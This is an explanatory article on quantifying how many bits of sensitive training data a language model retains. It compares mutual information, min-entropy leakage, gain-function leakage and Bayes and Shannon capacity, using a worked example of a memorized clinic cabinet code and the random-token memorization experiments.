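# Measuring how many bits of sensitive training data a model retains

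## What it means to say that a model retains bits of its training data

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a large collection of documents, the training data, by adjusting the billions of numbers inside it (the weights) until it predicts those documents well. Such collections contain material that someone would rather keep out of circulation, such as home addresses, medical notes, passwords, copyrighted novels or laboratory instructions that could help a person cause harm. Training leaves traces of some of this material in the weights, and researchers have prompted models to reproduce passages of it word for word. Privacy regulators, courts hearing copyright claims and developers preparing a release have reasons to ask how much of it a model retains.

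In information theory, one bit is the amount of information a person gains from the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. Security researchers have long used bits to measure how much a program reveals about a password, and Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used them to measure how much a language model retains about its training text. For example, suppose that one training record reads "The code for the clinic's drug cabinet is 480917", and that a machine picked the six digits at random.

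### Probabilities, codelength and entropy

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a passage is the product of these probabilities for the tokens it contains. If each digit of the cabinet code is one token, a model with no information about the code does best to give each digit a probability of 1/10, so the six-digit code has a probability of one in a million.

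Probabilities turn into bits through compression. A text to which a model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, and this number is the text's codelength under that model. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, describe the procedure, arithmetic coding, which works as follows:

- The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens, in proportion to their probabilities.
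- It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and goes on to the end of the text.
- The interval that remains has a width equal to the probability of the text. The encoder writes down a binary number that falls inside it, and anyone with the same model can retrace the divisions and recover the text.

Each binary digit halves the range in which a number can lie, so identifying an interval of width p takes about −log₂ p digits. For the cabinet code, that is log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits, with 3.32 bits for each decimal digit. In practice, the overhead is no more than 2 bits for a whole text, according to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026).

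Codelength is also what developers minimize in training. The usual training objective, the log-loss, is the sum of −log₂ p over the tokens of the training data, up to a choice of unit, so a model that improves on this objective compresses its training data better. If the trained model gives the true code a probability of 1/4 after the words "drug cabinet is", the codelength of the code has dropped from 19.9 bits to 2.

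Entropy is the average codelength over all the values a text could have had, when the encoder uses the true probabilities. The entropy H is the sum over all values x of p(x) × (−log₂ p(x)), and by Shannon's source coding theorem, no encoding can have a shorter average codelength. With a million equally likely values, each value takes 19.9 bits, so the entropy is also 19.9 bits. It would be lower if people picked the cabinet codes. If half of all clinics chose 123456 and the rest were spread evenly over the other values, 123456 would take 1 bit, every other value would take 20.9 bits, and the entropy would be about 11 bits. A thief who tried 123456 first would still open half of the cabinets, so security researchers often prefer measures such as min-entropy leakage, which are based on how likely the best single guess is to succeed.

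### Training as a channel

In quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, a system that takes a secret input and produces a visible output is a channel. In *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) write a channel as a table with one row for each possible secret and one column for each possible output. Each entry is the probability of that output given that secret. An observer starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible secret, and uses Bayes' rule to revise it after seeing the output.

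Training fits this description. *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage* (2023) treats a learning algorithm as a family of probability distributions over weights, one for each possible dataset. For the cabinet code, the table of these distributions has a million rows, one for each code the record might have contained. Each row holds many possible outcomes, because training usually involves random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the documents. If all the rows are identical, the weights carry no information about the code. The more the rows differ, the more an observer can infer. The mutual information between the code and the weights is the average drop in the code's entropy once the observer has seen the weights. Nobody could write this table out for a real model, but it defines the quantity that the various methods estimate.

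A second channel leads from the weights to the model's outputs. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) describes the whole sequence for image classifiers, from a fact about some training data to the data itself, then to the weights, and finally to the outputs an attacker collects by querying the model. The data-processing inequality states that processing in such a sequence cannot add information about the source, so an observer of the outputs learns on average no more than an observer of the weights. This is because anyone who has the weights can run the model and produce the outputs themselves.

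The two observers can learn very different amounts. Suppose the company that serves the clinic's model masks the last three digits of every number the model prints. Users can then learn at most 10 bits about the code, while a person with a copy of the weights may learn all 19.9. Golatkar and colleagues point out that a gap can also arise unintentionally, because many different settings of a large network's weights give the same outputs, and the sensitive data may affect which of them training arrives at. They do not count masking as forgetting, because the information is still in the model.

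The inequality requires that the secret reach the outputs only through the weights. A chatbot that looks up the clinic's files while answering can reveal the code even if its weights contain no information about it.

### Three choices behind every count

A number of bits has no meaning until the evaluator has fixed a secret, a prior and a form of access.

The secret is the specific content whose retention is being measured, treated as one draw from a set of possible values. In the clinic's record, it could be the six digits, the whole sentence, or the fact that the record was in the training data. That last secret has an entropy of at most 1 bit, because the record was either in the data or not. The choice of secret also determines what counts as a model "without the secret". Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*,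 retrained small models with single passages left out. To test the passage "I live in the United States of America", they deleted that exact combination of opening and ending but left the country's name everywhere else, because their secret was the combination, not the name.

The prior matters just as much. Take an observer who already has the first three digits, perhaps because the clinic's owner starts every code with the branch number. A thousand values remain, and the entropy of the code for this observer is log₂ 1,000, or 10 bits. The same model can now give away different amounts to different people:

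| What the weights reveal | Bits gained by an observer who starts with nothing | Bits gained by an observer who has the first three digits |
|---|---|---|
| The first three digits | 10.0 | 0 |
| The last three digits | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| All six digits | 19.9 | 10.0 |

None of these figures is more correct than the others. A regulator worried about strangers would use the middle column, and one worried about the owner's former employees would use the right-hand column. If a report gives "10 bits" without stating the prior, the figure could come from four of the six cells.

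Access is what the observer can see: the weights, the token probabilities, or only generated text. Token probabilities can reveal retention that is hard to detect from text alone. For example, a model might give the true code a probability of one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the rate of blind guessing. An observer who can read the probabilities sees this immediately, but one who can only sample text needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the code even once, and must still pick it out from the wrong codes. If the service always prints the most probable next token (greedy decoding), the code appears only if each of its digits is the most probable choice at its position.

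An observer's access also includes anything they have besides the model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the openly documented model OLMo 2, distinguishes three observers: one who has only the finished model, one who also has the checkpoint saved before its last stage of training, and one who follows the published recipe to train a comparison model. The closer the comparison is to the same model trained without a given document, the stronger the observer's inference about that document.

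### Memorization and general learning

A model can assign a short codelength to a text without having stored anything about that particular text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training record that pairs a request for 2¹⁰⁰ with the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. Thirty-one random digits would take 103 bits to encode. A model that can do arithmetic may give the right digits a probability near 1, and so a codelength near zero, even if it was never trained on the record. Morris and colleagues therefore divide what a model takes from its data into generalization, which is information about the process that produces such data (here the rules of arithmetic), and unintended memorization, which is information about the specific dataset.

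Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a model trained primarily on text, compressed speech recordings to 16.4% of their original size, while FLAC, a format designed for audio, compressed them to 30.3%. Stored training documents probably can't explain this result. The model was picking up regularities in the recordings as it processed them.

To separate the two parts, an evaluator needs to know how well someone who never saw the text could predict it. This is simple when the process that generated the data is known. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) follows models as they learn sequences built from an artificial grammar. On its scale, a naive model scores 0 bits and a model with complete knowledge of the grammar scores −14.51 bits. If a model scores below −14.51 bits on its training sequences, the extra compression must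 come from information about which sequences were in the training data, because knowledge of the grammar cannot lower the score any further.

The cabinet code is an even clearer case, because a random number offers nothing to generalize from. The only other explanation for a drop in its codelength is luck. The probabilities that a model assigns to the million possible codes add up to at most 1, so if training had nothing to do with the code, the chance that its codelength comes out k or more bits below 19.9 is at most 1 in 2 to the power k. A drop of 10 or more bits would happen by chance at most once in 1,024 cases, and a drop as large as the 17.9 bits in the earlier example at most about once in 250,000.

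Ordinary prose has no such known baseline. Tiwari and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The murder was committed by". Even if the training data contains that sentence ending in "John Doe", a model may well produce the name because it is a common placeholder. Their test compares the probability of an ending after its own opening with its average probability after many other openings drawn from the training data. In the largest OPT and Llama models they examined, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the older criterion labelled as memorized failed the new one. The test takes little compute because it needs no second model, but it only approximates retraining without the passage. On 50 passages for which they also retrained, the two scores had a correlation of 0.71. The test would also count a memorized slogan as merely common if the model had learned it so strongly that it followed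 almost any opening.

Researchers disagree about whether generating a training text is evidence that a model memorized it. Morris and colleagues argue that it is not necessarily a sign of memorization, since a suitable prompt can make a model output almost any string. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, consider that too strong. The probabilities a model assigns to similar texts known to be absent from its training data provide a baseline, and a probability well above that baseline is evidence that the model memorized the training text. Both groups agree that the evidence has to exceed some baseline of predictability. Memorized bits are one way to express the excess, calculated as the text's codelength under a reference that did not learn the text specifically, minus its codelength under the tested model.

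### The average run and the single model

Entropy and mutual information describe a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities, but an evaluator has only one model. Once the machine has picked 480917 and the developer has finished training, there is one code and one set of weights, and neither has an entropy. The mutual information in the channel is an average over possible training runs, with different codes in the record and different random choices during training, and most of those runs never took place. Morris and colleagues note that no one can measure the entropy of these variables from a single sample. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the mutual information they bound is hard even to define, because the quantities involved are fixed values.

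Morris and colleagues instead define retained information using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. This length is defined for a single string, without any probabilities. The information that a model holds about a text is then the number of bits by which the shortest program for that text shrinks when it can use the model's weights. Nobody can compute this quantity in general, so they estimate it with codelengths. They also prove that, averaged over runs, it agrees with the mutual information up to a constant that does not grow with the dataset. This is reassuring for a large dataset but much less so for a cabinet code, because the constant depends on how long a description the training process requires, which could easily exceed 20 bits.

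Subtracting entropies can also mislead for a single run. In the earlier example, half of the clinics' codes are 123456. If the weights reveal only whether this clinic's code is 123456, and it is not, the observer's entropy rises from 11 bits to 19.9, so the subtraction gives a loss of about 9 bits even though the observer has learned something true. Soares and colleagues discuss a smaller example of this, in which an observer learns the first bit of a secret and the subtraction gives −0.33 bits. They propose separating the observer's belief from the baseline used to measure its success, and judging the old belief by the best information now available. For the clinic, the old belief assigned each remaining code 20.9 bits and the new one assigns it 19.9, a gain of 1 bit. The gain is also 1 bit if the code is 123456, so the average over both outcomes is 1 bit. For a single model, the change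 in the codelength of the actual secret is therefore a more sensible measure than the change in the observer's overall uncertainty.

The data-processing inequality also holds only on average, so in a single run, someone who sees more heavily processed output can guess better than someone who sees less processed output. Soares and colleagues describe a database whose true answer is "no". A privacy mechanism happens to flip it to "yes", and a second mechanism happens to flip it back. An observer of the first output guesses wrongly with a confidence of 2/3, while an observer of the second guesses correctly with a confidence of 5/9.

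Most evaluators run one of two attacks instead of counting bits. One is extraction, which means getting a model to generate memorized training text, for instance by typing "The code for the clinic's drug cabinet is" and reading what follows. The attack counts as a success only if the model produces the text with a probability too high to be explained by how predictable the text is in general.

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data, usually from the probabilities the model gives to the record's tokens. The attacker must already have the record to test it, so a correct answer yields at most one bit, "in" or "out", and none of the six digits.

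## Choosing a leakage measure: mutual information, min-entropy leakage and Bayes capacity

By 2009, researchers in quantitative information flow were settling on mutual information as the standard measure of leakage. That year, Geoffrey Smith argued against it with two short programs. Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduce his argument.

### Smith's two programs

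Each program takes a secret number and prints an output that anyone can see. Suppose the secret is 64 random bits, so it has 2⁶⁴ equally likely values.

- The divisibility program prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and prints 1 otherwise.
- The nine-bit program always prints the last nine bits of the secret.

Neither program makes random choices, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the output. The nine-bit program has 512 equally likely outputs, so its entropy is 9 bits. The divisibility program prints 1 in seven cases out of eight, with a codelength of log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. In the remaining case it prints one of 2⁶¹ numbers, each with a codelength of 64 bits. Its entropy is the average codelength, 7/8 × 0.19 + 1/8 × 64, or about 8.17 bits.

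By this measure the nine-bit program leaks slightly more. But someone who sees the divisibility program's output can name the secret more than one time in eight. The nine-bit program's output leaves 55 bits unknown, so a single guess succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁵, about 3 in 100 quadrillion.

Researchers usually turn remaining entropy into a security guarantee with Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum probability that a guess is wrong. For the divisibility program, this minimum is 86%, close to the true value of 87.5%. For the nine-bit program, it is 84%, although a guess is almost certain to be wrong. Smith notes that nobody can tighten the inequality much in general, because the divisibility program nearly meets the bound. A program that leaves about 55 bits of remaining entropy may therefore have a serious leak or a trivial one.

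### Bayes vulnerability and min-entropy leakage

Smith proposed to start from the probability that matters to the attacker. Bayes vulnerability before observation is the probability of the most likely secret, because that is the best guess available:

V(before) = max over x of π(x)

Here π(x) is the prior probability of the secret x. After observation, the best guess depends on the output. If C(x, y) is the entry of the channel table for secret x and output y, then x and y occur together with probability π(x) × C(x, y). The observer picks the x that makes this largest, and adding up over the outputs gives the overall probability of a right guess:

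V(after) = sum over y of max over x of π(x) × C(x, y)

Min-entropy leakage is log₂ of V(after) / V(before). The name comes from min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely value.

If a program makes no random choices and its secret is uniformly distributed, each possible output lets the observer guess one secret correctly. V(after) is therefore the number of outputs divided by the number of secrets, and the leakage is log₂ of the number of outputs. The divisibility program has 2⁶¹ + 1 outputs and leaks 61 bits. The nine-bit program has 2⁹ outputs and leaks 9 bits. Subtracting these from the original 64 bits leaves 3 and 55 bits, which correspond to probabilities of 2⁻³ and 2⁻⁵⁵ of guessing the secret correctly.

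Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, describes min-entropy as a way to analyze the worst case. Worst case here means that the observer always makes the best guess, but the formula still averages over outputs. Smith's example of a password checker shows why averaging is useful. The checker reveals whether the secret equals one particular value. It has two outputs, so it leaks 1 bit, and the chance of a right guess doubles but stays very small. A measure based on the single worst output would assign the checker the same leakage as a program that prints the secret, because an observer who sees "yes" has the whole secret.

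### A model that stores the code one time in ten

The clinic's six-digit cabinet code shows how far apart the two measures can be for a trained model. Suppose that training stores the full code with probability 0.1 and otherwise stores nothing, and that anyone with the weights can tell which happened. The channel table has a million rows, one for each code, and a million and one columns, one for each code the weights might hold and one for "nothing". Each row has 0.1 in the column for its own code, 0.9 in the "nothing" column and 0 elsewhere.

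With a uniform prior, the code has an entropy of 19.9 bits. The observer learns the whole code one time in ten, so the mutual information is 0.1 × 19.9, or about 2.0 bits. The probability of guessing the code correctly is one in a million before observation and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.000001, or 0.1000009, afterwards. It increases by a factor of about 100,001, so the min-entropy leakage is 16.6 bits.

Both figures describe the same possible training runs, in which the observer gains 19.9 bits one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Mutual information is the average number of bits gained, whereas min-entropy leakage averages the observer's probability of success before taking the logarithm. Rare but complete disclosures therefore dominate min-entropy leakage. If training stored the code only one time in a thousand, the mutual information would fall to 0.02 bits, but the min-entropy leakage would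 still be 10 bits.

If a thief had the weights of 1,000 such models, each trained for a different clinic, and tried one code at each clinic's cabinet, the thief could expect to open about 100 cabinets. If each model instead always narrowed its clinic's code down to a quarter of the possible values, the mutual information would still be 2 bits, but the thief could expect to open only 0.004 cabinets. For someone concerned about break-ins, 16.6 bits is the more informative figure.

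A single trained model leaks either 19.9 bits or none. Soares and colleagues prove that averaging their measure of vulnerability for a single observation over all outputs gives the standard vulnerability after observation.

In practice, a language model that has not stored the code will often complete the sentence with six made-up digits. Suppose these digits are random and look just like a stored code. The thief's best guess is still whatever digits the model outputs, and these are still right about one time in ten, so the min-entropy leakage stays at 16.6 bits. The mutual information falls from 2.0 to 1.5 bits because the thief can no longer tell a stored code from an invented one.

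Smith raises a similar problem with his own measure. A program that prints all but the last three bits of a 64-bit secret leaks 61 bits, almost the same number as the divisibility program. An observer of the program that hides three bits is certain to find the secret within eight guesses. But if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the divisibility program may be more dangerous, because its observer knows when it has revealed the whole secret. Smith concedes that it is hard for a single number to cover such different threats, but considers one-guess vulnerability basic enough to serve as a foundation.

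### Gain functions: partial, repeated and risky guesses

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, extended Smith's measure to other kinds of attack. The evaluator lists the actions open to the observer and writes down a gain function g(w, x), which is the benefit of taking action w when the secret is x. Before observation, the observer chooses the action with the highest expected gain:

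V_g(before) = max over w of the sum over x of π(x) × g(w, x)

After observation, the observer makes this choice separately for each output, and V_g(after) is the average of the resulting gains. The g-leakage is log₂ of V_g(after) / V_g(before). If g is 1 for naming the exact secret and 0 otherwise, the g-leakage is the min-entropy leakage. To model three attempts, the evaluator lets each action be a set of three codes, with a gain of 1 if the set contains the correct code and 0 otherwise.

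For the model that stores the code one time in ten, and shows whether it did, four such gain functions give the following:

| What the thief has to get right | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | g-leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole code, in one guess | 0.000001 | 0.1000009 | 16.6 bits |
| The whole code, in three guesses | 0.000003 | 0.1000027 | 15.0 bits |
| The first three digits | 0.001 | 0.1009 | 6.7 bits |
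| Whether the last digit is odd or even | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.14 bits |

The model is about equally useful to the thief in the first three cases, where it raises the chance of success to about 10%. The number of bits differs because the thief's chance without the model was different in each case.

This is a general weakness of ratios, and it led to a second version of the measure. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* describes a database of 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords, from which a program reveals the password of one randomly chosen user. The chance of guessing the entire database rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, and the chance of guessing at least one password of the observer's choice rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. Both chances increase by a factor of 2¹⁰, so the ratio gives a leakage of 10 bits in each case. Additive leakage is the difference between the expected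 gains before and after the program runs, which is practically zero for the whole database and about 0.999 for a single password.

The same problem arises when an evaluator adds up the leakage for many secrets. Suppose 1,000 models each store their clinic's code independently with probability 0.1. On average, the models hold about 100 codes, or 2,000 bits, which is the total mutual information. The total min-entropy leakage is about 16,600 bits, which an evaluator could easily mistake for the amount of stored text. It measures the increase in an observer's chance of guessing all 1,000 codes at once, from 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰ to about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

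Issa, Wagner and Kamath defend the ratio in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018). They argue that the ratio describes the change better because the secrets people care about, such as passwords, are usually hard to guess, and that it is the more natural choice for a measure in bits. Alvim and colleagues suggest, roughly, that a leak is significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large. An evaluator can satisfy both groups by reporting the two probabilities alongside the number of bits.

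Penalties for wrong guesses require the additive version. Suppose a wrong code sets off an alarm, and the thief values being caught at −1, a successful theft at 1 and staying at home at 0. Without the model, the thief does best to stay at home, with a gain of 0. With a model that shows whether it has stored the code, the thief attempts the theft only when it has, for an expected gain of 0.1. The ratio of these gains is undefined because it divides by zero, but their difference is 0.1. If the thief cannot tell a stored code from a made-up one, nine attempts in ten would end in arrest, so the thief still stays at home and the additive leakage is 0. Additive leakage with this gain function therefore differs between the two models, while min-entropy leakage is the same for both.

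Mutual information also fits into this scheme. Alvim and colleagues show that it is the additive leakage for an observer who assigns a probability to every possible secret and is scored by the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true one. It is therefore the right measure for an observer who wants to predict or compress the secret. Mutual information and min-entropy leakage give different results for Smith's programs because they are defined for observers with different aims.

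### Bayes capacity

An evaluator often does not know what the observer already believes or wants to achieve. Bayes capacity covers this uncertainty with a single number, calculated from the channel table alone. Take the largest entry in each column of the table and add these entries up:

Bayes capacity = sum over y of max over x of C(x, y)

For the model that stores the code one time in ten, each of the million code columns has a largest entry of 0.1, and the "nothing" column has 0.9. The sum is 100,000.9, and its logarithm is 16.6 bits.

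Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, proved that no prior can give a larger increase in the chance of an exact guess, and that the uniform prior always reaches this limit. The later work on gain functions extended the bound to every non-negative gain function, a result known as the Miracle Theorem. The proof is short:

- After seeing the output y, the observer picks the action w that makes the sum over x of π(x) × C(x, y) × g(w, x) as large as possible.
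- Replace every C(x, y) in this sum with the largest entry in column y. Since no gain is negative, the sum cannot get smaller.
- The largest entry is now a common factor. What is left of the sum is the expected gain of action w under the prior alone, which is at most V_g(before).
- Adding up over all outputs shows that V_g(after) is at most the Bayes capacity times V_g(before).

The second step fails if gains can be negative, as in the example with the alarm. The thief could add 1 to every gain to remove the negative values. The difference would still be 0.1, but the ratio would become 1.1, or 0.14 bits. This number depends on the arbitrary choice to add 1 rather than some other constant.

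The bound is most useful when the prior is uneven. Suppose again that half of all clinics use 123456 and the rest are spread evenly over the other codes. The model raises the probability of guessing a clinic's code from 0.5 to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. The min-entropy leakage falls from 16.6 to 0.14 bits, while the mutual information falls only from 2.0 to 1.1 bits and is now the larger of the two. The Bayes capacity is still 16.6 bits because the channel has not changed.

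The full 16.6 bits of leakage could still harm someone. Alvim and colleagues prove that for any prior that gives every secret some probability, there is a gain function whose leakage equals the capacity. It rewards each correct guess in inverse proportion to the secret's prior probability. In the clinic example, this gain function would describe a thief who gains almost nothing from opening a cabinet with the code 123456, perhaps because clinics with valuable drugs choose unusual codes. The model multiplies that thief's expected gain by about 100,001.

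Alvim and colleagues show that the Bayes capacity of the original channel also bounds what an observer can learn about other secrets through the one the model has stored, however the secrets are correlated. For example, if the observer knows that the clinic's owner uses the same six digits for an alarm at home, the model's weights can reveal the alarm code even though the model has never seen any text about the alarm. This bound matters for sensitive training data because nobody can list in advance every fact that someone might later connect to a record.

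Issa and colleagues derived the same quantity from a guessing problem. An observer wants to guess an attribute of the secret, and the attribute may be partly random. Because the evaluator does not know which attribute it is, they define maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which the output can raise the chance of a correct guess, over all such attributes. This equals the logarithm of the sum of the column maxima, taken over the secrets with a prior probability above zero. When that includes every secret, maximal leakage is the logarithm of Bayes capacity. This value stays the same if the observer chooses the attribute only after seeing the output, accepts an approximate answer or makes several guesses. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) proves a matching identity for more general versions of both measures. *Compositional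 security and collateral leakage* (2016) describes this capacity as the most robust estimate of leakage.

### Shannon capacity

Shannon capacity, an older worst-case measure from information theory, is the largest mutual information a channel can have under any prior. It is the highest rate, in bits per use, at which a sender can transmit messages reliably through a noisy channel, if the sender can use the channel many times and choose the encoding. For the model that stores the code one time in ten, the capacity is 2.0 bits, because the uniform prior also maximizes the mutual information.

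*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains why Shannon capacity is a poor fit for leakage. Shannon's theorem concerns the limit of many uses of a channel, while an attacker usually receives one output or a few. Nobody encoded the clinic's record to survive noisy training, and the thief can benefit from the runs that happened to store it even without a reliable method. Issa and colleagues conclude that Shannon capacity underestimates leakage because it measures the improvement in guessing only for attributes of the secret that an observer can reconstruct reliably.

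Braun and colleagues give a small example with three secrets and three outputs. Each row of the table contains the probabilities of the three outputs for one secret:

| Secret | Channel C | Channel D |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| x₂ | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |
| x₃ | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 |

The largest entry in every column is 2/3, so both channels have a Bayes capacity of 2, or 1 bit. With a uniform prior, each doubles the chance of a right guess from 1/3 to 2/3. Yet the Shannon capacity is 1/3 of a bit for channel C and 2/3 of a bit for channel D. Each output of channel D rules out one secret, so an observer with two guesses always succeeds, compared with five times in six for channel C. The higher Shannon capacity of channel D reflects this advantage but is misleading about the risk from a single guess, which is the same for both channels.

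For programs without random choices, the two capacities are equal. The Shannon capacity of Smith's divisibility program is about 61 bits, the same as its min-entropy leakage, because some prior makes all of its 2⁶¹ + 1 outputs equally likely. Training involves random choices, so the capacities may differ. Mutual information never exceeds maximal leakage, which is the logarithm of Bayes capacity, but Issa and colleagues prove that maximal leakage can exceed any fixed multiple of mutual information. For example, if both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand and an output gives the correct one 55% of the time, the mutual information is 0.007 bits and the maximal leakage is 0.14 bits, about 19 times as much. This factor grows as the accuracy approaches 50%.

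*Sibson α-Mutual Information and its Variational Representations* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2026) surveys a family of measures with an adjustable order, α, that includes both mutual information and maximal leakage. The measure equals mutual information at order 1, never decreases as the order rises, and equals maximal leakage at infinite order. For the stored code with a uniform prior, order 2 already gives 13.3 bits, because higher orders give more weight to rare but large disclosures.

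The following table collects the results for the model that stores the code one time in ten, with a uniform prior:

| Measure | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 2.0 bits | By how many bits does the model shorten an encoding of the code, on average over training runs? |
| Min-entropy leakage | 16.6 bits | By what factor does the model raise the chance of guessing the exact code at the first attempt? |
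| g-leakage for the first three digits | 6.7 bits | By what factor does it raise the chance of success for an observer who needs only those digits? |
| Additive leakage | 0.1 | How much more often does a single guess succeed? |
| Shannon capacity | 2.0 bits | How many bits per training run could someone transmit reliably through many runs? |
| Bayes capacity | 16.6 bits | What is the largest factor by which the model can raise anyone's expected gain, for any prior and any non-negative gain function? |

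### Objections to min-entropy leakage

Boreale and Pampaloni's *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes the choice between Shannon entropy and min-entropy as a long-standing debate. The main complaint about min-entropy leakage is that it assumes an observer who makes one guess and gains nothing unless that guess is exactly right, so it can be zero even when the output changes the observer's beliefs considerably. Alvim and colleagues use the example of a test for a cancer that affects one person in 125. The test detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 7% of healthy people. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9%, but the best single guess is "no cancer" whatever the result, so the min-entropy leakage is 0. The leakage could also be 0 for a model that made an unlikely diagnosis ten times more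 likely.

Allowing several guesses is less of a problem because, as Smith points out, m guesses succeed with at most m times the probability of the best single guess. If the best single guess at a cabinet's code has a one in a billion chance of being right, and the cabinet locks after three wrong codes, an attacker's chance of opening it is at most three in a billion.

In *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow*, Malacaria (2011) raises a different objection. Smith's contrast depends on the uniform prior, and Malacaria argues that an analysis of a program should not depend on anything outside it. If the secret is always a multiple of 8 but otherwise random, the divisibility program leaks 61 bits and the nine-bit program leaks 6. If the secret is never a multiple of 8, the divisibility program leaks nothing and the nine-bit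 program leaks almost 9 bits. Mutual information and min-entropy leakage are equal in both cases.

Malacaria proves that this agreement between mutual information and the probability of a correct guess holds for any two deterministic programs when one leaks at least as much as the other under every prior. One program leaks at least as much as the other under every prior exactly when it lets an observer distinguish every pair of secrets that the other does. Neither of Smith's programs meets this condition relative to the other, so their ranking can depend on the prior and the measure.

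The objection is weaker for a trained model, because the evaluator usually has a particular secret in mind and can partly describe its prior. Training also involves random choices, which Malacaria's theorem excludes. A similar result, which Alvim and colleagues call the Coriaceous Theorem, covers random channels. One channel never leaks more than another, whatever the prior and gain function, if and only if it is equivalent to the other channel followed by further processing. The data-processing inequality therefore holds for all of these measures. One model is rarely equivalent to a processed version of another from a separate training run, so the evaluator has to choose a measure before ranking them.

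The result also depends on whether a measure counts correct guesses or wrong ones. *Bayes Security* (2020) examines a measure based on the probability of a wrong guess after observation, divided by the probability before it. When training stores the code one time in ten, the probability of a wrong guess drops from 99.9999% to 90%, a ratio of 0.9, where 1 would mean no leakage. In the same case, the probability of a correct guess rises by a factor of 100,001. *Bayes Security* notes that the two kinds of measure behave very differently despite their similar formulas.

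### Objections to Bayes capacity

Capacity bounds the leakage to every observer, so it can be much too high for the actual one. For the cancer test, the column maxima of 0.90 and 0.93 add up to 1.83, so the capacity is 0.87 bits, while the min-entropy leakage at the true rate of cancer is 0. For the clinics that favor 123456, the capacity is 16.6 bits and the min-entropy leakage is 0.14. A developer who had to keep the capacity low might discard useful data to protect against a thief who doesn't exist. Capacity is still less strict than local differential privacy, which limits the effect of every output, however improbable.

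A low capacity is more informative than a high one. Issa and colleagues show that the output cannot raise the chance of guessing any attribute of the secret by more than 1 − 1/K, where K is the Bayes capacity before taking the logarithm. If the capacity is 0.1 bits, K is 1.07, and nobody's chance rises by more than 7 percentage points, whatever they knew before. At 16.6 bits, the bound is 99.999 percentage points, which rules out almost nothing, so the evaluator needs a prior to find out whether the danger is real.

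The other difficulty is that capacity requires the whole channel table, which nobody can write out for a real model. An evaluator therefore has to estimate capacity from samples or find an upper limit. The logarithm of Bayes capacity is at most log₂ of the number of possible secrets, and also at most log₂ of the number of possible outputs. For a single cabinet code, the number of secrets gives the smaller of these two limits, 19.9 bits. For an entire training set, the smaller limit may come from the number of settings the weights can take.

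## Upper limits from storage capacity

A trained model's weights are a file, and a file of n bits has only 2ⁿ possible contents, so mutual information and the logarithm of Bayes capacity are at most n bits. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold at most 128 billion bits about its training data in bf16, which uses 16 bits per parameter, and at most 64 billion bits in int8, which uses 8.

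Morris and colleagues prove that if records are independent, the mutual information between the weights and each record, summed over all records, cannot exceed the entropy of the weights.

Summed over many secrets, min-entropy leakage can far exceed the amount of stored text and can even exceed the size of the file. Suppose a 30-bit file names one of 1,000 clinics, picked at random, and gives its cabinet code. For any one clinic, the file raises a thief's chance of guessing the code from one in a million to about one in 1,000, a leakage of 10 bits. The sum over all the clinics is 10,000 bits. An evaluator who uses min-entropy leakage can therefore apply the limit to a single secret, or to the whole dataset as one secret, but not to a sum over secrets.

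### The random-token experiments

Ordinary training uses only part of the available space. To find out how much, Morris and colleagues trained models on random tokens, which offer nothing to generalize from. The experiment works as follows:

- Draw N sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704 bits and the dataset 704 × N.
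- Train a small model from scratch on these sequences, for a million steps with 2,048 sequences per step.
- Add up the codelengths of all the training sequences under the trained model, and subtract the total from 704 × N. The difference is the number of memorized bits.
- Repeat with larger datasets until the number of memorized bits stops rising. The highest value is the model's storage capacity.

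One model with four layers and 3.7 million parameters had a capacity of 13.0 million bits, enough to store about 18,500 sequences of 704 bits each. Such a model can memorize all of a 5,000-sequence dataset, in which case the measured total reflects only the size of the dataset. If it is trained on 100,000 sequences, it can store at most 130 bits per sequence on average.

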